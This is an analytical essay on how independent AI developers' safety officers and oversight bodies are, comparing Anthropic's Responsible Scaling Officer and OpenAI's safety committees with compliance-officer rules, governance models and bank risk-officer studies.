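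How the board would split over a dispute is hard to predict. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that before the share sale one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. If the three directors elected by the Trust had supported an RSO and the other three had supported the chief executive, he would have decided a dispute to which he was a party. A single vacancy can therefore cancel the majority on which the design depends.

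The Trust has weaknesses as a protector of safety staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The membership supports the second point. Besides Bernanke, the trustees in late October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. None of them specialises in the behaviour of AI models. If the chief executive and the RSO gave them conflicting accounts of a test result, they would need help to judge who was right, which is one reason the Trust's power to request an outside review is valuable. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly,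 but a body meant to be independent of management would do well to discourage such moves.

Outside shareholders can do little to make the Trust do its job. Sharma found that an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10 per cent of a defined pool of voting shares for a year and keeps at least that much throughout the litigation. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce it.

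A director can help the RSO only after learning of a dispute. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that decisions on releasing a dangerous model go to the board. In the scaling policy, the company promises to brief the Trust regularly, but it does not specify that the RSO will give the briefings. The people best able to protect the RSO may therefore hear the RSO's view only if management passes it on.

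### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members to renewable one-year terms, so it could remove members without dismissing them by letting their terms expire.

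At OpenAI, the power to refuse a release lies with a separate body, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls OpenAI's business, owning 26 per cent of it and holding the power to appoint and remove all of its directors. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In a memorandum signed that month with California's attorney general, who was reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI gave the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that otherwise meets the company's own thresholds.

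This is a real veto, and Altman cannot remove it by replacing an employee. It rests on an agreement with a public official, which OpenAI presumably cannot rewrite alone, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. On questions of safety and security, the memorandum also requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is meant to put them in the position of a fund's independent directors on those questions.

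However, many people sit on both OpenAI's foundation board and its commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but that it is hard for directors in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

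The advisers who know the models cannot stop a release, and the independent committee that can stop one meets only from time to time. How well this works depends on what the committee hears from the advisers. If an adviser whom Altman has overruled can go straight to Kolter, the two bodies together may be stronger than a single RSO. If the committee hears only management's summary, its veto will mostly go unused because it may not learn of problems, just as fund directors heard nothing about late trading before 2003.

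### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The frameworks that four other developers published in early 2025 relied on committees and senior executives, and none created a post like the RSO's.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an early-warning level for a dangerous capability. The council also periodically reviewed how the framework was working. At Meta, research and product teams and other reviewers examined the risk that remained after safeguards, and a leadership team could approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Microsoft left the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, and placed the process under internal audit and board oversight. xAI wrote in a draft that it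 intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger.

A committee has some advantages over one officer, since members can share the blame for an unpopular objection and a chief executive cannot easily dismiss six people at once. But nobody on a committee has to object personally, and an outsider cannot hold any one member responsible for failing to stop a release. Microsoft's use of internal audit is the feature most familiar from banking. None of the four frameworks restricted management's power to replace the people who took part.

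### How far the law makes the promises binding

Legislators have drawn on these voluntary documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The American laws contain little about the position of safety officers, possibly because the frameworks also contained little about it.

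SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not require a designated officer or give one access to the board, and a company could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee of the chief executive's subordinates.

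A promise is enforceable under SB 53 only if it appears in the framework the statute requires. Anthropic addresses the statute in documents separate from its scaling policy. If the chief executive released a model without the RSO's agreement, Anthropic would break its scaling policy, but it would break SB 53 only if those documents contained the same promise. The separation has a practical justification, because the policy and the statute define catastrophic risk differently, but it also leaves the rules about the RSO mostly voluntary.

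SB 53 applies to the voluntary policy indirectly, by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company would risk violating it by announcing that its RSO had approved a release when the RSO had refused. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, a false account of its release process might also mislead investors, and securities law has much larger penalties than SB 53's $1 million. Both laws penalize a company for lying about whether it followed the officer's decision, but neither requires the company to follow it.

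New York's legislature initially went a little further with the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version would have required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, much as the Sentencing Guidelines do. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the June text is a better guide to legislators' aims than to developers' obligations.

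The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of these texts on internal responsibility. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories with the most capable models agree to assign four tasks to identified people or bodies: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that the risk management works. Oversight goes to a committee of the board or an independent body. Monitoring goes to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. The company must provide adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

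The rule about the monitoring executive is the closest AI regulation has come to the thinking behind independent compliance officers. A chief science officer could hardly satisfy it. A signatory could keep its chief science officer as safety officer in name and give the monitoring task to somebody else, but the two would then have to work out whose judgement counted. The code separates incompatible duties, which removes one reason for an officer to stay quiet, but it doesn't protect the monitor's job, so an officer could still stay quiet for fear of dismissal.

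A developer that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is not yet clear how European officials would judge a company that filled every role on its organisation chart but ignored the people it appointed.

### An officer who can propose changing the rule

Critics of self-regulation have an objection more fundamental than any missing clause. The RSO enforces a policy that the RSO can also propose to change, together with the executive whom the policy is supposed to restrain. Enforcement would achieve little if they could loosen the policy whenever the company was about to breach it.

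The policy's history partly supports the objection. After evaluations were overdue in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard it was preparing for its most dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated that standard for a new model. According to GovAI, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide recommendations alone.

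Anthropic has given reasons for each change. It argued that the three-month interval forced its teams to rush tests that needed more care. It judged that a few employees able to steal the model added little risk, because the misuse it feared at that stage would come from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. It defended the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses while others continue loses its influence and leaves the least careful to set the pace. When it announced version 3.0, it presented the rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience of what had worked and what had not.

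Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, and a policy on a technology that changes every few months needs frequent revision. Some amendments have also made the policy stricter, such as those that gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. It is normal for a compliance officer to recommend new rules. A fund's CCO must do so every year, and whoever applies a policy daily is likely to know best where it fails.

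A fund's CCO can suggest a better procedure for preventing market timing but cannot suggest that the fund stop obeying securities law. The RSO's policy has had no comparable legal minimum, and statutes are only beginning to set one. Internally, Anthropic requires its board to approve each change to the policy in consultation with the Trust. Because the Trust's consent is not required, it cannot block an amendment directly, although it elects most of the directors who vote on it.

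Under the policy, the chief executive "and" the RSO will propose changes, so an RSO who refused to join a proposal might be able to stop the chief executive from weakening the rules. Like the veto over releases, this works only if the chief executive cannot replace the RSO.

The developers' reply does not answer the objection about timing. Anthropic promises to publish an amended policy on or before the day it takes effect. It can therefore relax a requirement on the same day a model would have breached it, leaving employees and outsiders no time to object before the change applies. A waiting period, or a rule that amendments do not apply to models already under assessment, would preserve nearly all of the flexibility the company wants. It would also let an RSO tell an impatient colleague that the current rule applies to this model even if the rule may be wrong.

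### The five tests side by side

The table compares the two American compliance models with the published arrangements at the two AI developers. The OpenAI entries describe the Safety Advisory Group, the nearest equivalent of an officer, and mention the foundation's committee where that committee holds the power. The terms of appointment come from the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework.

| Test | Sentencing Guidelines | SEC fund rule | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's advisory group |
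|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and direction | Company chooses; a senior person has overall responsibility | Board and a majority of independent directors approve the appointment | Policy does not state who appoints or directs the officer | Leadership appoints members; the group advises the chief executive or a designate |
| Board access | Direct access; express right to speak in person needed for the 2010 exception | Private meeting with independent directors at least once a year | Officer and chief executive send decisions to the board and Trust; no right to private meetings | Foundation's safety committee provides oversight from outside management |
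| Removal | No rule | Board and a majority of independent directors must approve | No rule | One-year terms, renewable by leadership |
| Pay and resources | Adequate resources; no rule on pay | Board and a majority of independent directors approve pay; no minimum staff or budget | Officer oversees resources for the policy; no rule on pay | Leadership decides |
| Power to stop a decision | "Appropriate authority", undefined | None | Decides jointly with the chief executive; no rule for disagreements | None; the foundation's safety committee can halt a release |

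## Why independence might help, and why it might fail

An officer constrains executives only by finding a problem, reporting it to someone who can act, and persuading that person to act. The chance of stopping a breach is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A rule that strengthens one step can therefore lower the overall chance if it weakens another step enough.

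The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an officer inside the business finds a breach with probability 0.8, because colleagues talk and the records are easy to get, while an outsider finds it with probability 0.5. An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss reports a discovery with probability 0.4, and a protected officer does so with probability 0.9. The table shows the probability of stopping the breach if executives act on one report in five, three in five, or all of them.

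| Officer | Heeded 0.2 | Heeded 0.6 | Heeded 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected insider | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Protected outsider | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Protected insider | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The protected insider does best in every column. This is roughly why the SEC let fund advisers employ the compliance officers whom only fund boards can remove. But if executives heed only one report in five, even a protected insider stops one breach in seven. An unprotected insider whom executives always heed stops a larger share of breaches (0.32) than a protected outsider whom they heed three times in five (0.27).

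The ranking depends on the assumption that protection affects only the officer's willingness to report. If colleagues confide less in a protected insider, and the chance of finding a breach drops from 0.8 to below 0.36, the company would do better to leave the officer unprotected. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Executives would soon stop listening to an officer who objected to everything, even though that officer would never miss a breach.

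### What keeps an officer quiet

The obvious reason for a compliance officer to stay silent is fear of dismissal. Another is collusion with the person they supervise, which Tirole (1985) analysed in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, a supervisor sits between a principal at the top and an agent who does the work. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works. The supervisor has some evidence of it and makes a report, which may be false. In a company, the board would be the principal, the chief executive the agent and the compliance officer the supervisor.

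If the principal can see every payment among itself, the supervisor and the agent, it can pay the supervisor a fixed salary regardless of what the supervisor reports. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can pay the agent according to the report. This fails if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the worker has delivered the output. If faults reduce the worker's pay, the engineer and the worker can understate the faults and split the pay the worker would have lost. The principal then learns nothing from the engineer and would do better not to hire one.

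Tirole treats that result as an extreme case. If the principal later observes something related to quality, the supervisor's pay can depend on that observation, which makes supervision useful again. He also expects most secret rewards to take forms other than money. A chief executive might offer a compliance officer a promotion or an easier working life. Executives who cannot remove an officer for an honest report can still reward a dishonest one, so a board that wants candour also has to watch the officer's pay and next job.

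Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which in Tirole's view helps explain why organisations use consultants and move civil servants between posts. But rotation makes the first step harder, because an officer who moves on every two years will know less about where to look.

A fixed salary also gives the officer no financial reason to investigate thoroughly. Tirole sets this problem aside by taking the supervisor's effort as given. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a second kind of bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this danger under certain conditions, which depend on how readily monitoring produces information and how much it costs. A compliance officer would rarely need to make such a bargain openly, because never asking for a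 file is much easier to excuse than falsifying a report about it.

### Why executives may tell an independent officer less

The best-known argument against simple independence comes from *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), which models a single board that advises and monitors the chief executive and often depends on him for information. He likes advice but also likes being in control. If he shares what he knows, the board advises him better, but it is also more likely to overrule him. A more independent board finds monitoring easier and so does more of it.

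Let *I* be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and *b* the value the chief executive places on control. Let *V* be his uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and *v* the uncertainty that remains after an informed board has advised him. If *b* is greater than *v*, he shares his information only when

*I* ≤ (*V* − *v*) / [*v* × (*b* − *v*)]

The top of the fraction is his gain from better advice. If he shares information, the chance that the board takes over the decision rises by *I* × *v*. When that happens, he loses control, which is worth *b* to him, but gets a better-informed decision, worth *v*. Above the threshold he tells the board nothing, and the board monitors badly because it knows too little. Shareholders may then prefer a friendlier board. If he values control very highly, however, a board friendly enough for him to share information with may be so friendly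 that shareholders do better with a fully independent one, even though it lacks his information.

The result depends on the same board both advising and monitoring the chief executive. When Adams and Ferreira assign these roles to separate boards, and assume that the advisers do not pass on what they hear, full independence is always best for the monitoring board. The chief executive still tells the monitors nothing if he values control enough, so they must rely on what they discover themselves. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence does not improve governance unless the board also gets better access to information.

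Compliance officers usually both advise the business and test its compliance, since the Basel Committee expects them to do both. An executive who wants informal advice on a doubtful product may hesitate to ask the person who will report it to the board. A company can reduce this problem by giving the officer direct access to records, so the officer does not depend on executives to volunteer facts. It could also punish executives who conceal information. Adams and Ferreira leave such punishments out of their model, partly because part-time directors may not know what to ask for. A full-time officer is more likely to know, so the model probably overstates the problem for compliance officers.

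### When a power to refuse deters

An officer with a veto can block a decision without persuading anyone. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the title word for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and examined when the law should make them liable for failing to do so. An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts is a standard example. Anthropic's RSO is also a gatekeeper if the policy's requirement of a joint decision is binding as written.

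Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they monitor. A compliance officer is even more financially dependent than an audit firm, which has many clients rather than a single employer.

A veto can also fail when nobody overrides it. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who proposes one of two assets and a risk manager who approves or rejects the proposal. The assets initially have the same expected value, but one is riskier. Public evidence then indicates which is more likely to pay off. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier asset even when the evidence favours the safer one. The risk manager also earns something if an asset succeeds, but approving it leaves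 less capital for other traders.

The risk manager helps mainly by influencing what the trader proposes. The trader knows that a poor proposal will probably be rejected, so she more often makes a good one. This deterrence weakens if her pay rises more steeply with large gains, if the risk manager's pay does, or if the risky asset becomes riskier. It can also fail if she can offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a job on the trading floor, and she can offer more when she has more to gain. In the basic model, the trader makes poor proposals because her potential gain is large enough to justify trying for an unlikely approval, not because anyone ignores the risk manager.

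### How equity changes the officer's incentives

The same model shows what happens when the officer shares in the gains. In this example, again with invented numbers, the evidence favours the safer asset and is right either 70 or 55 per cent of the time. A risk manager who earns the same bonus from either asset approves a proposal with a probability equal to its chance of success. One whose bonus is twice as large for the risky asset is twice as likely to approve a proposal for that asset. The table shows how many times larger the trader's bonus must be for the risky asset than for the safer one before she proposes the risky asset against the evidence.

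| Risk manager | Evidence right 70% of the time | Evidence right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Same bonus for either asset | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Double bonus for the risky asset | 2.7 | Any larger bonus is enough |

Doubling the risk manager's bonus for the risky asset removes most of the benefit of having a risk manager when the evidence is good. When the evidence is poor, the company would be better off without one, because a risk manager with this bonus rejects the safer asset more often than the risky one.

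Giving the officer no stake in the company's success would not work either. A risk manager who gained nothing from any success would have no reason to approve anything, and the trader would have no reason to choose well. The officer should want the company to succeed without gaining more from its biggest gambles. A fixed salary from a healthy company comes close to this, unlike a large shareholding. An officer who fears for the value of their shares will be more careful, but mainly about problems that investors are likely to discover soon and punish heavily.

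Boards could instead reward careful work directly. Hamdani and Kraakman (2006) argue in *Rewarding Directors* that penalties lose much of their advantage over rewards when the misconduct is negligence and the behaviour is hard to observe from outside. Careless risk assessment by an officer fits that description. A board could pay a bonus for thorough assessments, whether they supported or opposed a launch, but the directors would need enough expertise to recognise a thorough one.

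### Programmes for show

All of these models assume that someone at the top wants the truth. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, uses a legal argument rather than a formal model to consider companies in which nobody does. Its premise is that companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective compliance programme, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether the programme works. If the law reduces liability for companies that display those signs, a company can get the reduction without preventing any misconduct.

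A company might want such a programme if breaking the law is profitable because penalties are low or detection is unreliable. It might also want one if its managers collect the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. Vague legal standards help both kinds of company. When lawmakers leave a word like "effective" undefined, businesses and the compliance professionals who advise them supply much of its meaning, and both have their own interests in how it is defined.

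Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law. But even sincere companies have to pay for the visible signs of compliance, because a court may treat them harshly if they don't.

Admati (2026) similarly concludes in *Profitable Misconduct* that penalty discounts for compliance programmes or self-reporting can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. In another invented case, a crime earns a company $15 million and carries a 50% chance of a $36 million fine, so the company expects to lose $3 million by committing it. If a programme that detects nothing reduces the fine to $24 million, the company expects to gain $3 million. A programme that raised the odds of detection could reverse this, so the discount's value depends on how well prosecutors can distinguish effective programmes from ineffective ones. *Compliance Gatekeepers* proposes giving companies credit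 for relying on outside compliance experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability or, at a minimum, transparency.

An officer can be cosmetic too, and the Justice Department's question about stopped or changed deals helps prosecutors to spot one.

### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

Lawyers and compliance officers have long disputed whether the compliance officer should work in the legal department. The health department's inspector general advises against it, and the CFTC forbids it at swap data repositories, but many companies still place the officer there.

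The best argument for separation is that when the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, bad news reaches the board through someone whose job is to defend the company and who therefore has a reason to soften it. The officer also cannot easily investigate a transaction that the general counsel approved.

The best argument against separation is that it may weaken the other two steps. The general counsel often attends the meetings where executives make decisions, and executives find it hard to ignore a chief lawyer who says a plan is illegal. A separate compliance department may hear of the plan later and have less influence. Employees may speak more freely to a lawyer, because legal privilege can keep the conversation out of court. Lawyers also have a licence to protect, and SEC rules require those who represent public companies to take evidence of a serious violation to the board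 if executives do not respond properly. Finally, two departments may give different opinions, and executives can choose the more convenient one.

Adams and Ferreira's model suggests a way to weigh these arguments. Separation lets executives confide in a lawyer who advises them while someone else monitors them, but they will keep confiding only if the lawyer doesn't pass on what they say. The compliance officer then needs independent sources. The officer loses little by working apart from the lawyers if breaches leave traces in data the officer can read, such as hospital bills or trading records, but loses more if proof depends on what people meant, as it often does in bribery. A company that keeps compliance and legal together can still give the officer an express right to speak to the board alone.

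For an AI safety officer, separation from the research department matters more than separation from the legal department, because most objections will concern danger rather than legality. But separation from the legal department is starting to matter too, because California now penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a general counsel a reason to control what safety staff write down.

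### Which assumptions hold for an AI developer

Few people can judge how dangerous a new model is, and many of them work for the company that built it. An outside officer would therefore be at a greater disadvantage in finding problems than an outsider at a bank. Tirole's remedy of rotating supervisors is also hard to apply because qualified replacements are scarce, and some will have worked with the people they would supervise or will hope to work for them later.

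Adams and Ferreira assume that the monitor depends on the chief executive for information, which is only partly true of AI companies. A developer can let its safety officer test the model directly and read the raw results, without relying on an executive to share them. This gives the officer real independence only if they have staff who can design tests and notice when a result looks wrong.

Paying an officer by results, Tirole's other remedy, would work badly because a reckless release will usually cause no catastrophe and a careful one might still cause harm. The board would learn little about the officer's judgement from outcomes for years, and by then the officer may have sold any shares.

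Landier and colleagues' assumptions fit more closely. Executives with large shareholdings have a great deal to gain from a successful model, and an RSO who is also a co-founder shares in that gain. If safety tests are noisy, the weak-evidence column of the bonus example applies. Better tests would then strengthen a veto, even with no change to the rules about the officer. Giving the officer a fixed salary would also help, though it would have little effect on a founder who already holds shares worth billions.

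Competition makes executives less willing to wait for the officer's conclusion. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race to seize trading opportunities. Risk management costs more when time is short, and each firm that abandons it puts more time pressure on the others. Every firm may then rationally abandon it, even though all would be better off if they kept it. The same could happen among AI developers if the first to release a model gains a lasting advantage and thorough testing takes weeks. An officer whose job is secure might report every problem and still lose the argument, because the directors would be right that the company would lose its lead if it waited and its competitors didn't.

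The assumption that a company's leaders would benefit from an honest report is the hardest to transfer to AI. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders want the most valuable project, and in the model by Landier and colleagues, a bad choice of asset destroys the firm's own value. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. Directors who cared only about shareholders might therefore listen carefully to a well-protected safety officer and release the model anyway.

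## What statistical studies, experiments and surveys show

Banks offer the best data on whether strong officers change what executives do. Listed American banks publish the names of their senior executives, the pay of the top five and details of their board committees, and the 2007–08 financial crisis showed which banks had taken the most dangerous risks. Most quantitative research therefore concerns the chief risk officer (CRO). There is much less direct evidence on compliance officers, and little beyond opinion on AI safety officers.

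### Rank, pay and large losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which owned 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. (The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2013.) From the banks' filings for 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things about each bank:

- whether it had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
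- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined these six items into an index, using a standard statistical technique that weights the items by how they vary together. Four items concern the officer's existence and status, and two concern the directors. None covers who can dismiss the CRO or who the CRO reports to, so the index leaves out much of what lawyers mean by independence.

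Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7 per cent. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. An increase of one standard deviation, a fairly large difference between banks, was associated with tail risk 5.4 per cent lower when they compared banks with each other, and 13.2 per cent lower when they followed the same banks over time. For the typical bank, the average fall on those days would then be about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent instead of 4.7. That is a modest improvement, though it might matter to a bank with little capital.

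Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. The researchers warn against relying on the size of the crisis estimates, because the banks being compared may differ in many other ways.

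The pay ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most cases it is a guess about the CRO's standing. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in only a fifth of the annual observations. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-highest earner. If a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. They argue that these substitutions make a relationship harder to find, which is probably right.

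When the researchers split the index into the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, the directors' experience and the frequency of their meetings accounted for most of the index's association with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in the crisis. Over the whole period, banks with higher relative pay for the CRO tended to have lower tail risk than other banks. When the researchers followed the same banks over time, the full index had a statistically significant association with lower tail risk, but neither part did on its own. These results suggest that raising a CRO's salary alone would do little to reduce a bank's risk.

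Research on mortgage lenders is consistent with the main result. Ellul and Yerramilli report that *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found that borrowers defaulted less often on loans from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Elsewhere in their own paper, though, Ellul and Yerramilli describe this share as a measure of the chief financial officer's power. If that description is right, the finding concerns powerful finance chiefs and is weaker evidence about independent risk officers. The main finding of Keys and colleagues was that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, which suggests that outside supervision and internal control may not always reinforce each other.

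### Cautious banks appoint strong officers

All these comparisons face the problem of reverse causation, since a bank's caution may explain both its strong CRO and its small losses.

Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them cautious and half bold, and that CROs have no effect at all. In a crisis, each cautious bank loses 10 per cent of its value and each bold one loses 30 per cent. Forty of the cautious banks have a strong CRO, but only ten of the bold ones do. The banks with strong CROs will then lose 14 per cent on average and the others 26 per cent. A researcher who could not observe how cautious each bank was might wrongly conclude that strong CROs had saved their banks 12 per cent of their value.

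Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this possibility. Russia's default in 1998 caused heavy losses at some American banks. If banks choose their controls to suit their risks, the banks that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most. Instead, banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks, and they made no greater effort to catch up. This suggests that banks have fairly fixed cultures, which determine both how much risk they take and how strong an officer they want. It is evidence for the sceptical reading of the main result.

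Following the same bank over time controls for traits that never change, such as a long-standing culture of caution. It does not control for changes that happen together, as when a new chief executive sells the risky assets and promotes the CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank does not control its rivals' reforms, so the predicted part of its index should not reflect changes in its own risk appetite. A stronger index was still associated with lower tail risk.

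The method works only if rivals' reforms affect a bank's later losses solely through its own risk function. That is open to doubt, because banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result.

Because of reverse causation, a simple comparison could also hide a real benefit from good risk officers. A bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a good risk officer, and banks with big derivatives businesses and thin capital did tend to have a higher index.

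### Who the CRO reports to

Reporting lines bear more directly on independence. The best-known study of them, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), compared how 372 American banks governed themselves in 2006 with how their shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. It had information on the chief risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of these banks, mostly larger ones.

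During the crisis, the shares of banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board did 24 percentage points better than those of similar banks, while the shares of banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. The comparison banks had neither arrangement. The average bank in the sample lost 26 per cent of its value. These estimates suggest that an otherwise average bank would have lost almost none of its value if its CRO reported to the board, and more than half if its CRO reported to the chief executive.

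But only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One unusual bank in either group could change the estimate a lot, and the basic calculation also adjusts for 14 other characteristics. The result held with more variables and with profits in place of share prices, but these checks reuse the same 13 banks. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between banks might explain the findings and that they had no good way to rule this out. A gap of more than 50 points seems too large for the reporting line alone to have produced. The boards that wanted to hear directly from a CRO were probably unusual in other ways too.

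They also found that having the chief risk officer among a bank's top executives made no detectable difference to its share price. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. In the basic estimates, it had to meet more than six times a year before the association turned positive, and the average committee met about four times.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a higher proportion of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some of the calculations did significantly worse. The same was true of banks with a higher proportion of directors with a background in finance. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, directors' independence from management gives a risk officer less support than reformers often hope, because a director can be independent of the chief executive and still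 want more risk than the chief executive does.

### Banks that appointed a CRO and took more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), a sociological study, followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that worried regulators. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks can use them to insure against losses or to gamble.

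Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. One is that many chief risk officers (CROs) came to see their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and thought that a wide margin of safety wasted shareholders' money. According to the American Sociological Association, which publishes the journal the study appeared in, Pernell argues that they promoted derivatives as a way to bring a bank's risk up to the allowable limit. A CRO with these views would not restrain anybody, even if senior, well paid and secure in the job.

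The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something virtuous to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed an expert to watch over risk, other managers may have watched it less carefully themselves. The University of Toronto, where Pernell works, compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. That comparison doesn't fit this explanation, because other managers could become less careful even if the expert were competent.

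Hiring a chief risk officer may not cause a bank to expand in derivatives, even if the hire comes first, because a bank that has already decided to expand has a good reason to hire one beforehand. Growth in derivatives is also not a direct measure of harm, since derivatives can reduce a bank's losses.

### When the law forces the appointment

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it gave researchers something closer to an experiment. Listed banks with assets of at least $50 billion had to have a chief risk officer by January 2015, and those with at least $10 billion had to have a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares how risk changed at banks that had to act to comply and at large banks that already had the officer or the committee. Because the law required the first group to act,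 those banks' own caution is a less likely explanation for any later change in their risk.

After the Act, risk fell both at the 14 banks that had to create a risk committee and at the 38 that already had one, but it fell no further at the 14. More surprisingly, share volatility rose at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, relative to the comparison group, by about 23 per cent of the typical level.

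However, only four banks had to appoint a CRO, while 19 already had one. The 19 had also become riskier than the four during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall when it ended. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer statistically significant. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold and found no effect of risk committees, but too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make the same comparison for CROs.

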